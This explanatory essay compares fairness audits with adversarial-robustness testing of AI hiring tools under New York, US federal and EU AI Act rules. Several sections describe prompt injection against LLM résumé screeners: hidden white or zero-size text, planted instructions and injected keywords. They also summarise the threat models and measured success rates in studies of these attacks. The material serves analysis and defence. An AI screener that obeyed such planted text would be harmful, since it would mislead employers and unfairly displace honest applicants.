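# Why algorithmic audit rules measure fairness but rarely adversarial robustness

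## What fairness audits and robustness tests measure

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated decision tool against stated criteria. The tool's maker, its user or an outsider may conduct it. Much of the lawmaking on these audits concerns hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Other American and European rules also cover hiring software, in different ways. Most of these rules concern fairness between demographic groups, and few require evidence that a tool still works when people tailor its inputs to influence the output.

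An employer that receives 200 applications for a job, 100 from men and 100 from women, might use a tool to rank the résumés. A language model scores each résumé against the job description, and a recruiter interviews the applicants with the highest scores. An auditor could ask whether the tool advances men and women at similar rates. A separate question is whether an applicant can move up the ranking without being better qualified.

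*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which even minimal self-promotional text could shift a candidate's rank and occasionally lifted a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The advantage shrank quickly as more candidates added such text.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

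$$\text{impact ratio of group } g = \frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. For tools that return a score instead of a yes or no, a Local Law 144 audit replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and calculates the impact ratio the same way.

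Under the four-fifths rule, US federal enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

The rule dates from 1978 federal guidelines, which appear in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) and allow exceptions in both directions. A large gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.8, but one fewer woman advancing would lower it to 0.6. A small gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio of 0.82 passes, but the nine-point gap is nearly thirteen standard errors wide, too large to attribute to chance.

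The four-fifths rule is a screening device. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the EEOC itself has described it as "merely a rule of thumb". The legal concept behind it is disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

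That second step concerns whether the tool works at all. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" But in a disparate-impact case, the employer has to defend the tool's link to the job only after someone has shown a gap between groups. If men and women can fool the tool equally well, the employer may never have to defend it.

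The EEOC may rescind the interpretive parts of the federal guidelines. Its 2026 agenda projected a final decision to do so in November, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact liability would remain because Congress wrote it into the statute.

### Robustness and the worst case

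Robustness is how well a tool keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) separates two branches of the research. Non-adversarial robustness concerns noise and drift in the data, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and its images differ from those the model learned from. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has chosen in order to change the tool's output.

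Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, found that the audit literature uses "stability", "reliability" and "robustness" for overlapping ideas. They used "stability" more narrowly, to mean that small changes in the input lead to small changes in the output.

Adversarial robustness has to be measured differently because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Suppose there are ten résumés and ten permitted edits to each, which makes 100 edited versions. For three of the résumés, exactly one edit flips the tool's decision, and the other 97 versions leave it unchanged. A tester who samples edits at random will report that the decision stays the same 97% of the time, but applicants who look for an edit that works will find one for three of the ten résumés.

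The worst-case measure captures the applicant's side of this. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the résumés as first written, $f(x)$ the tool's decision on a résumé, and $A(x)$ the set of all versions of it that the attacker is allowed to submit. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x') = f(x_i) \text{ for every } x' \in A(x_i) \,\}$$

$R$ is the share of cases whose output stays the same under every change the attacker is allowed to make. In the example, $R$ is 0.7.

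This measure is adapted from image recognition. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines "robust accuracy" as the share of images that a model classifies correctly and continues to classify the same way under every permitted change to the pixels. A decision about whether to interview someone, unlike the label for a photograph of a cat, seldom has an agreed right answer, so the version above counts only whether the decision changes.

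Nobody can compute $R$ exactly for a realistic tool, because no tester can try everything a person might write on two pages. Even for images with tiny permitted changes, the exact calculation is NP-hard for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), so no efficient general method is known. Testers therefore run an attack, a concrete search for a change that works, and count how often it fails. A successful attack proves that such a change exists in that case, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on $R$. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise notes that there may be undiscovered image attacks more powerful than the standard ones.

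The result of a robustness test also depends on how many steps the tester spends searching for an attack. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended image classifier, but some images took thousands of steps to fool defended models. A tester who stopped at ten steps would have reported those defended models as more robust than they were.

The main difference between the two kinds of evidence is that an auditor can compute a fairness ratio from outcomes the employer has already recorded, while a robustness result requires someone to try to change those outcomes. This is necessary because hiring logs don't include, for example, the score a résumé would have received with an added line of white text.

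Sampling more ordinary traffic does little to show how a system performs under attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary might find one directly. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. For the same reason, they see little value in replaying old attacks against a new defence. They call instead for adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs attacks to get around it.

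### Threat models and attack success rates

The usual measure in such a test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the output as the attacker wished. *RobustBlack* states that this rate equals one minus robust accuracy when a tool handles every unaltered case correctly. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the ten-résumé example, the same tool has a rate of 3% if every edited version is an attempt, and 30% if each applicant gets to choose the best edit.

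A robustness test therefore needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. Carlini and colleagues organise it under goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and adds the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey mostly about robots, notes that success rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable. For example, a vendor's tool with a reported attack success rate of 2% may be as weak as a competitor's with 20%.

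*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) defines a threat model for résumé screening in which the employer or vendor running the tool is trusted and the candidate is not, because the candidate supplies the document and gains from a good score. Candidates control everything in the document, including its styling and metadata, but cannot change the employer's instructions to the screening model, the surrounding code or the model itself. They want a better score than their qualifications warrant, without a human noticing. Because a recruiter may open the file, any added text must be readable by the model but invisible on the page.

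Barach also defines a successful attack. The test compares the altered résumé with the original, and the attack succeeds if the score rises by more than ten points out of a hundred, the verdict moves to the most favourable class, or the model follows the planted instruction. The last condition is looser, because a model could follow the instruction without the candidate gaining anything. Barach tested this on only 104 synthetic documents and a simulated screener, so the definitions are more useful than the scores, and they show that a usable threat model for hiring can be written on one page.

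The set of allowed changes is harder to define for résumés than for images. Image researchers typically let each pixel change by a small amount, on the assumption that this won't change what the picture shows. In a résumé, changing three letters can turn a "BSc" into a "PhD", while reformatting the whole document can leave everything relevant to the job unchanged. Malware research offers a better model because, as Carlini and colleagues note, an altered program must still do its harmful work, however different its code looks. The equivalent for hiring would be to allow any change that leaves the applicant's actual qualifications the same.

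A hiring threat model should probably also state how many applicants are trying to manipulate the system at once. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* found that the benefit to each applicant collapsed when many did so in the same way, and warns that tests of isolated attacks can give a badly wrong estimate of a system's vulnerability.

### Four kinds of input change

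"Any change that leaves the qualifications alone" still lumps together conduct that few people would judge alike.

Some changes to a system's input are accidental. Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from job applicants' documents. Crystal frequently computed different scores for the same résumé depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as raw text. Both products also gave substantially different profiles for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn page. The file-format result is better evidence of noise, because people write different things on LinkedIn than on their résumés.

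An applicant can also tailor a résumé honestly by describing real experience in the advertisement's vocabulary and moving the most relevant job to the top. This is strategic input, meaning input that a person shapes to get a better decision, but all of it is true and visible.

Deceptive hidden text is another kind of strategic input. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) sorts the content of such attacks on résumé screeners into instructions to the model, invisible keywords, fabricated experience and text that contradicts the job's stated requirements. Applicants can hide the text in white type on a white background, in a zero-size font or in a comment in the file's code. The technique is called prompt injection when the text is meant to change the judgement of a language model that reads it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden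 injections in about 1% of real résumés. Visible lies, which a human reader might also believe, are a related problem, but Barach treats them as a matter of truthfulness and leaves them out of the threat model.

Finally, an outsider who is not an applicant may attack the data or the model. Nolte and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, from model poisoning, which manipulates the trained model. Both differ from evasion, in which the attacker alters only the input when the model is used, as an applicant does with white text.

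The law has good reasons to treat errors and deliberate attacks differently. A tool's maker can do a lot to prevent errors caused by file formats, but very little to stop outsiders from devising new attacks. Nolte and colleagues see this reasoning behind Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter them. Honest tailoring involves no wrongdoing, so if it changes a ranking too much, the remedy is a better tool. A filter that mistook tailoring for an attack would reject people for describing themselves well.

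Hidden text is the awkward case because the applicant has acted deceptively, yet much of the harm falls on other applicants, who can neither see the text nor protect themselves from it. The employer and vendor are the ones in a position to catch it. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third party" describes an applicant the employer invited to send in a document.

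## What New York City's hiring law and the federal guidelines require

Local Law 144 defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact, according to the text on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation. The audit must compare the groups listed on the EEO-1, a form on which larger private employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers to the EEOC each year. The form does not cover age or disability, so the law does not require comparisons by either.

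The words "not be limited to" leave room for other tests, such as whether the tool predicts job performance or whether applicants can fool it. But the city council named only disparate impact and left the details to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists what an auditor must calculate "at a minimum", and everything on the list is used to compare demographic groups.

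### Which tools need an audit

The rule covers fewer tools than the statute's wording suggests. Software counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives equal weight to a résumé score, a work sample and a reference check doesn't need an audit, even though hidden text in the résumé could raise that score and change who gets the job.

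The rule also leaves out software that only translates or transcribes text, such as a program that converts a PDF résumé. This conversion can turn white text on a white page into ordinary words that the scoring model reads. The scoring model still needs an audit, but the required calculations use only its outputs, so nobody has to check the converted text.

The statute exempts junk email filters, firewalls and antivirus software, provided they don't materially affect people. A filter that rejected résumés containing hidden text would affect people, so it might need its own bias audit. An audit would be sensible, because the filter could mistake unusual formatting for deception, and might do so more often for some groups than for others.

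### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown.

The rule includes a worked example of a résumé screener with 2,571 applicants. The screener selected 48% of the men and 47% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.979. Combining sex with race or ethnicity reveals larger gaps. The ratio is 0.84 for all Black applicants but 0.806 for Black men, just above the four-fifths threshold. In the smallest group, seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advanced, for a ratio of 0.789. One more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are unstable, an auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than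 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

For tools that return scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scored above the median. This count ignores how far each score is from the median. Suppose the median is 60 and half of each group scores above it, but the men in the upper half score 95 and the women 61. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top tenth will interview only men.

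The rule gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men scored above the median, against three of 12 Asian women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. The example includes no verdict because the law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's results. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating that law, but it must decide what to do under the other federal, state and city laws against discrimination.

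### Whether the auditor may use manipulated résumés

The rule requires auditors to use historical data, meaning data collected while employers were using the tool on real candidates. Auditors may use test data, meaning any other data, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. In the city's example, an employer with three years of significant data "may not rely on a bias audit conducted using test data".

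A résumé that an auditor edits to see whether the score changes is test data. Historical data includes any manipulated résumés that real applicants submitted, but it does not show which ones were manipulated or what they would have scored otherwise. So the required audit of an established tool cannot be based on test data, the only kind that can reveal a weakness to manipulation.

An auditor can still test for adversarial robustness as an extra. The required calculations are a minimum, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says auditors may provide further explanation of the data or calculations. Auditors have more freedom with new tools, because an employer without enough historical data may rely on test data, and the department deliberately set no requirements for test data so that best practices could develop. An auditor could build a test set in which half the résumés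 carry hidden text, as long as the published summary described how. But the only mandatory output would still be a comparison of groups, and the ratios might look perfect if the hidden text helped weak candidates in every group equally.

The law permits tests with manipulated inputs but mildly discourages them. The employer pays for the extra work, gets no legal credit for it and creates a record of the tool's weaknesses. Writing about internal checks for disparate impact, National Law Review warns that a candid self-assessment can become discoverable, meaning that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see it, and suggests routing such work through lawyers. The same risk would apply to a report showing that applicants can raise their scores by adding a line of white text. The public might not learn of the finding, because the summary that employers must post covers only the date of the audit,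 the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and their rates and ratios.

Several other features of the law would make it a poor vehicle for robustness testing even if the city added a line requiring it:

- **Timing.** An audit is good for a year, whatever happens to the tool in the meantime. A vendor could replace the underlying language model in the second month, and a trick that failed on the old model might work on the new one.
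- **Pooled data.** Employers may rely on records from several companies if they contribute their own, or if they have never used the tool. Those companies need not have hired for the same kind of job. A tool that screens software engineers, who may know how to hide text in a file, could pass through its audit on data about warehouse staff.
- **Responsibility.** The duty to make sure that an audit took place falls on the employer or employment agency. The vendor, which is in the best position to fix a weakness, has no such duty, although it may arrange an audit voluntarily.
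- **Skills.** Auditors must be impartial. They may not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for, or have a financial interest in, its vendor or an employer that uses it. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and its definition of independence does not ask for any experience of attacking software.

The law also gives applicants a little help in shaping their documents. At least ten business days before using a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. This is a good rule, and honest applicants benefit most from it. The notice probably adds little to what a job advertisement already reveals. Still, it would be natural for a law that requires this notice to also require some check on what happens when applicants adjust their documents in response.

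### The federal origin of the formula

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in the notice of its final rule, describes the selection rates and impact ratios as consistent with section 1607.4 of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted these federal guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, in 1978.

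The Guidelines grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such requirements could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. So from the start, the legal question was both whether a requirement excluded one group more than another and whether it was related to job performance.

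New York took only the first half. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means showing by an accepted method that it is related to the job. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence, whose definitions appear in Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks them:

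| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | What it might look like for a résumé scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour | People with high scores later get better performance reviews |
| Content | The content of the procedure is representative of important aspects of the job | The scored items match tasks that the job involves |
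| Construct | The procedure measures identifiable characteristics that matter for success in the job | The score measures, say, programming ability, and programming ability matters |

The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential requirements in the documentation rules for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. For example, an employer must describe how it measured job performance and report the averages and spread of the scores.

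Manipulation bears on all three kinds of validity, but the link to criterion-related validity is the easiest to put into numbers. Let $r$ be the correlation between honest scores and job performance. Suppose that manipulation adds points unrelated to either, and that $k$ is the variance of those added points divided by the variance of the honest scores. The correlation then falls to

$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+k}}$$

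Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.40 with performance. Half the applicants, chosen without regard to merit, then add hidden text that raises their scores by 20 points. The added points have a standard deviation of 10, so $k$ is 1 and the correlation drops to 0.28. The score then accounts for 8% of the variation in performance, down from 16%. If men and women had the same distribution of honest scores and used the trick equally often, the impact ratio would be 1 both before and after.

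A validation study would catch this only if the people in it were manipulating their scores. Employers often validate a test on their current staff, who have no reason to hide white text in a résumé. The result would be 0.40, which would be accurate for the staff, but the tool would perform much worse on applicants. A study that follows real applicants after they are hired would do better, but it takes months or years, and the tricks may have changed by then.

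### Faking and test security

Industrial psychologists knew about this problem long before language models existed. An applicant who fills in a personality questionnaire can usually guess that the employer prefers "I finish what I start" to "I lose interest quickly". Someone who has seen an ability test's questions in advance can score well without the ability.

The older rules do address security. The Guidelines tell employers to give applicants a reasonable opportunity to retake a test, but allow reasonable steps to keep the procedures secure. The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, go further and call for reasonable efforts to protect the integrity of scores by removing opportunities to obtain them through fraud or deception. The Standards are not law, but the issuing agencies intended the Guidelines' validation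 provisions to be consistent with them. An expert witness could therefore criticise a validation study that ignored an obvious way to cheat.

This test security provision is the closest thing to a robustness duty in American employment testing before AI, though the resemblance is weak. Test security mostly means preventing known kinds of cheating by keeping questions secret, checking identities and watching people while they work. These methods don't transfer well to résumés, which applicants write at home and are supposed to tailor. An employer can also take reasonable steps to protect a test without measuring how much a score changes when someone tries to manipulate it.

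The bigger limitation is that, as in a lawsuit, the employer has to justify a procedure only after a gap between groups has been shown. The Guidelines expressly do not require validity studies of procedures that have no adverse impact, so an employer with equal selection rates can also skip any check for cheating that a good study would have included. This makes sense in an ordinary discrimination dispute, because a useless test that treats everyone alike wastes the employer's money without disadvantaging any protected group.

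The Office of Legal Counsel doubts that the exemption from validation helps employers much. It argues that employers often can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until they study it, and that virtually every practice has some impact on some group. If that is right, the duty to validate is broader in practice than the text suggests. But a vendor with a year of good impact ratios would have a strong argument that its customers don't need to validate the procedure.

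### The EEOC's 2023 guidance on AI

While Burrows was chair, the EEOC began applying existing civil rights law to hiring technology. In May 2023 it published technical assistance on adverse impact from software, algorithms and AI. Technical assistance explains how an agency interprets the law but creates no new obligations.

The agency explained that an algorithm that helps choose whom to hire can be a selection procedure under the Guidelines, and that an employer may be liable for a tool even if an outside vendor designed it. It suggested that employers ask vendors what they had done to check for large differences in selection rates, and encouraged employers to keep checking for themselves. It also cautioned that passing the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show a procedure was lawful.

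The document dealt only with the first step of a disparate-impact case. The EEOC expressly set aside the later question of whether a tool validly measures job-related traits, where evidence about manipulation would have belonged. An employer that followed all the advice would have produced figures much like those in a New York bias audit. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

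### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The law firm Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's stated policy, which is to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible in all contexts. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases low priority.

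The legal case for the retreat came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that can be liable for the gap alone has a reason to close it by considering race in hiring. Because the government may not require employers to discriminate by race, the office argues, it may not pressure them to do so either. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others.

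To avoid the conflict, the office reads Title VII narrowly, treating disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent. Under this reading, plaintiffs must show that the particular practice caused the gap and prove that an equally effective alternative with less impact was available. Employers have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, because the office presumes that selection procedures are related to the job.

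That last change matters most for robustness. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose résumé scorer had an adverse impact would need evidence that the scores are related to job performance. Under the office's reading, the employer could perhaps defend the tool by showing that it saves recruiters time. Applicants' ability to inflate their scores would then hardly be relevant, unless the tool were so easy to fool that using it was irrational. Gaming would be a bigger problem for a plaintiff, because a proposed alternative that applicants could easily game would not be "equally effective".

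The office has a fair point that the Guidelines are burdensome, since few small employers could satisfy them without a consultant. Its presumption that selection procedures are job-related is harder to reconcile with Title VII. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion on this question with the plaintiff, but Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991, and the statute now requires the employer to "demonstrate" the link to the job. The office relies on the fact that the statute doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity". Burrows sees the administration's campaign as an attack on a foundational civil rights protection.

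The opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It is not a court ruling, but Crowell expects employers to use its arguments in future lawsuits. Other agencies have already acted on the same view. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis (2026). Federal agencies must still use job-related and professionally developed selection procedures.

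Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that the EEOC has split its withdrawal from the Guidelines into two proposals. The first would rescind the interpretive part, which tells employers how to assess adverse impact and validate a selection procedure. It had reached the White House by October, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The second would end the duty to keep records on the impact and validation of selection procedures, and has to go through public comment first. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported that in late October the EEOC also revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring.

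### What remains in force

Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, so employers will still need to defend tools that produce large gaps, but without an official method for doing so. National Law Review says employers would lose a safe harbour and a roadmap, and considers it an open question whether courts will keep treating the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive. They might, since those principles rest on decades of research and case law. The EEOC says the plan would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

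State and local laws also remain in force, and some are expanding. New York City's formula should outlast the Guidelines because the city wrote the full calculation into its own rule and mentioned the federal section only as background.

The city's demographic categories are more exposed to federal changes because both the statute and the rule define them by what employers must report on the EEO-1. The EEOC's Republican majority voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending that report, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of employers. The EEOC (2026) took comments on the proposal until 24 August. If it becomes final, Local Law 144 will refer to categories on a form that nobody has to file. A court could read the law as keeping the categories that were on the form at the law's date, and the city could remove the doubt by listing the categories itself.

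A shortage of data may be a more practical problem. Seyfarth points out that the EEO-1 and the record-keeping rules together give employers a legal basis for asking applicants their race and sex. Some employers may stop asking once that basis is gone. New York does not let auditors infer race or sex from names or other clues, so more audits would have to use other employers' records or test data. Auditors who build test sets could include manipulated résumés with little extra work, though the city's rule would not require it.

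## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require

Unlike Local Law 144 and the federal guidelines, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, explicitly mentions attacks on a tool's inputs. Much like older EU laws on medical devices, it requires a company to meet a set of requirements before selling its product. The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as an employer, the deployer. The requirements on accuracy, bias and security apply only to high-risk systems and fall mainly on the provider, whereas New York's audit duty falls on the employer.

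### How hiring and credit tools become high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that other EU safety laws already cover, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes education, employment and law enforcement. Point 4 covers recruitment, and its examples, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, include tools "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Nolte and colleagues also mention university admissions and creditworthiness as high-risk uses, so a lender's scoring model has to meet the same robustness requirements as a résumé screener.

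*Employment*, a European Commission page of worked examples, classifies a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. This seems broader than New York's definition, which excludes a score that the employer weighs equally with other criteria.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not materially influence the decision and meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Scoring a person's skills and likely performance will usually count as profiling, so few résumé-scoring systems could qualify.

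In the Commission's view, software that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database can be exempt. As in New York, this extraction step can turn white text on a white page into ordinary words. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system. But if the extraction software is part of a larger scoring system, the requirements cover the whole system.

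### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the full text as *Article 15* in its online copy of the Act.

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. A New York bias audit, by contrast, describes one period in the past. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, because the Act doesn't specify a minimum score or a test.

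Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. An employer should therefore learn something about how well the tool resists manipulation, but these provisions give applicants no right to see the instructions.

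Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered inputs, so a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified and a tool shortlists 100 people, 60 of them qualified, it has classified 920 applicants correctly, for an accuracy of 92%. Then 20 unqualified applicants use hidden text to take the places of 20 qualified ones. Accuracy falls only to 88%, because the tool still correctly rejects most applicants, but the qualified share of the shortlist falls from 60% to 40%. A provider could truthfully report only the four-point drop in accuracy.

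Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, including those that arise from its interaction with people. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backup systems.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after their release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if some applicants get interviews with the help of hidden text, a screener that keeps learning from recruiters' choices will treat them as examples of good candidates. It may then start to favour whatever else those applicants have in common, such as a university or a previous employer, and would continue to do so after the provider blocked the hidden text. Nolte and colleagues note that fairness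 researchers have studied biased feedback loops more than robustness researchers have. They add that feedback can also affect a model trained only once, because its decisions may change who applies, and that paragraph 1 may require providers to deal with this.

Paragraph 5 is about attackers. High-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

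- data poisoning, such as planting thousands of fake career histories on a website from which the provider collects training data;
- model poisoning, such as tampering with a pre-trained language model that the provider builds on;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data;
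- "model flaws", which the Act does not define.

Article 15(5) requires protective measures but does not explicitly require providers to attack their own systems. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, without specifying that the tests must include attacks. Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing, but only for the most powerful general-purpose models. A provider could hardly show that a defence works without attacking it, but the Act leaves open how thorough the attacks must be.

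### The bias duties in Article 10

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must look for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must have practices to prevent and correct them.

The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and does not require providers to calculate impact ratios. However, Nolte and colleagues read its annex on technical documentation as requiring providers to measure accuracy separately for the groups on which they intend the system to be used. A tool that is equally accurate for men and women can still select them at different rates if the share of qualified applicants differs between the two.

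The EU requires work on both fairness and robustness but gives no number for either. New York's rules, by contrast, set a precise fairness duty and no robustness duty.

Bias work gets one kind of legal help that robustness work lacks, an exception to EU privacy law. That law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, which makes it hard to check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. The amending law of July 2026, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the exception for bias testing into a new Article 4a and widened it to cover deployers and the makers of other AI systems. Under the exception, a provider may process sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. New York's rule, by contrast, gives real applicants' records priority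 over test data.

Robustness testers have less need for an exception because they can add white text to invented résumés without knowing anyone's ethnicity. They would need sensitive data only to find out whether manipulation, or a filter against it, affects some groups more than others.

### Where the wording of Article 15 is unclear

Nolte and colleagues match the two main paragraphs of Article 15 to the two branches of robustness research, paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. The branches differ in whether someone caused the problem on purpose. Paragraph 5 uses the term cybersecurity, which also covers matters such as the theft of a model.

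Other EU texts distinguish robustness from cybersecurity differently. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the AI Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and so does recital 27 of the Act. (Recitals explain a law's purpose but are not strictly binding.) The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts accidental causes as cyberthreats too. Its definition matters because a certificate under that law can count as proof that an AI system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

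The required level of protection is also hard to determine. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues resolve this by reading paragraph 4 as the more specific rule. The Act still allows for some remaining risk and requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the standard will rise as defences improve. A vendor's failure to address prompt injection in 2022 might have been excusable then but would not be today.

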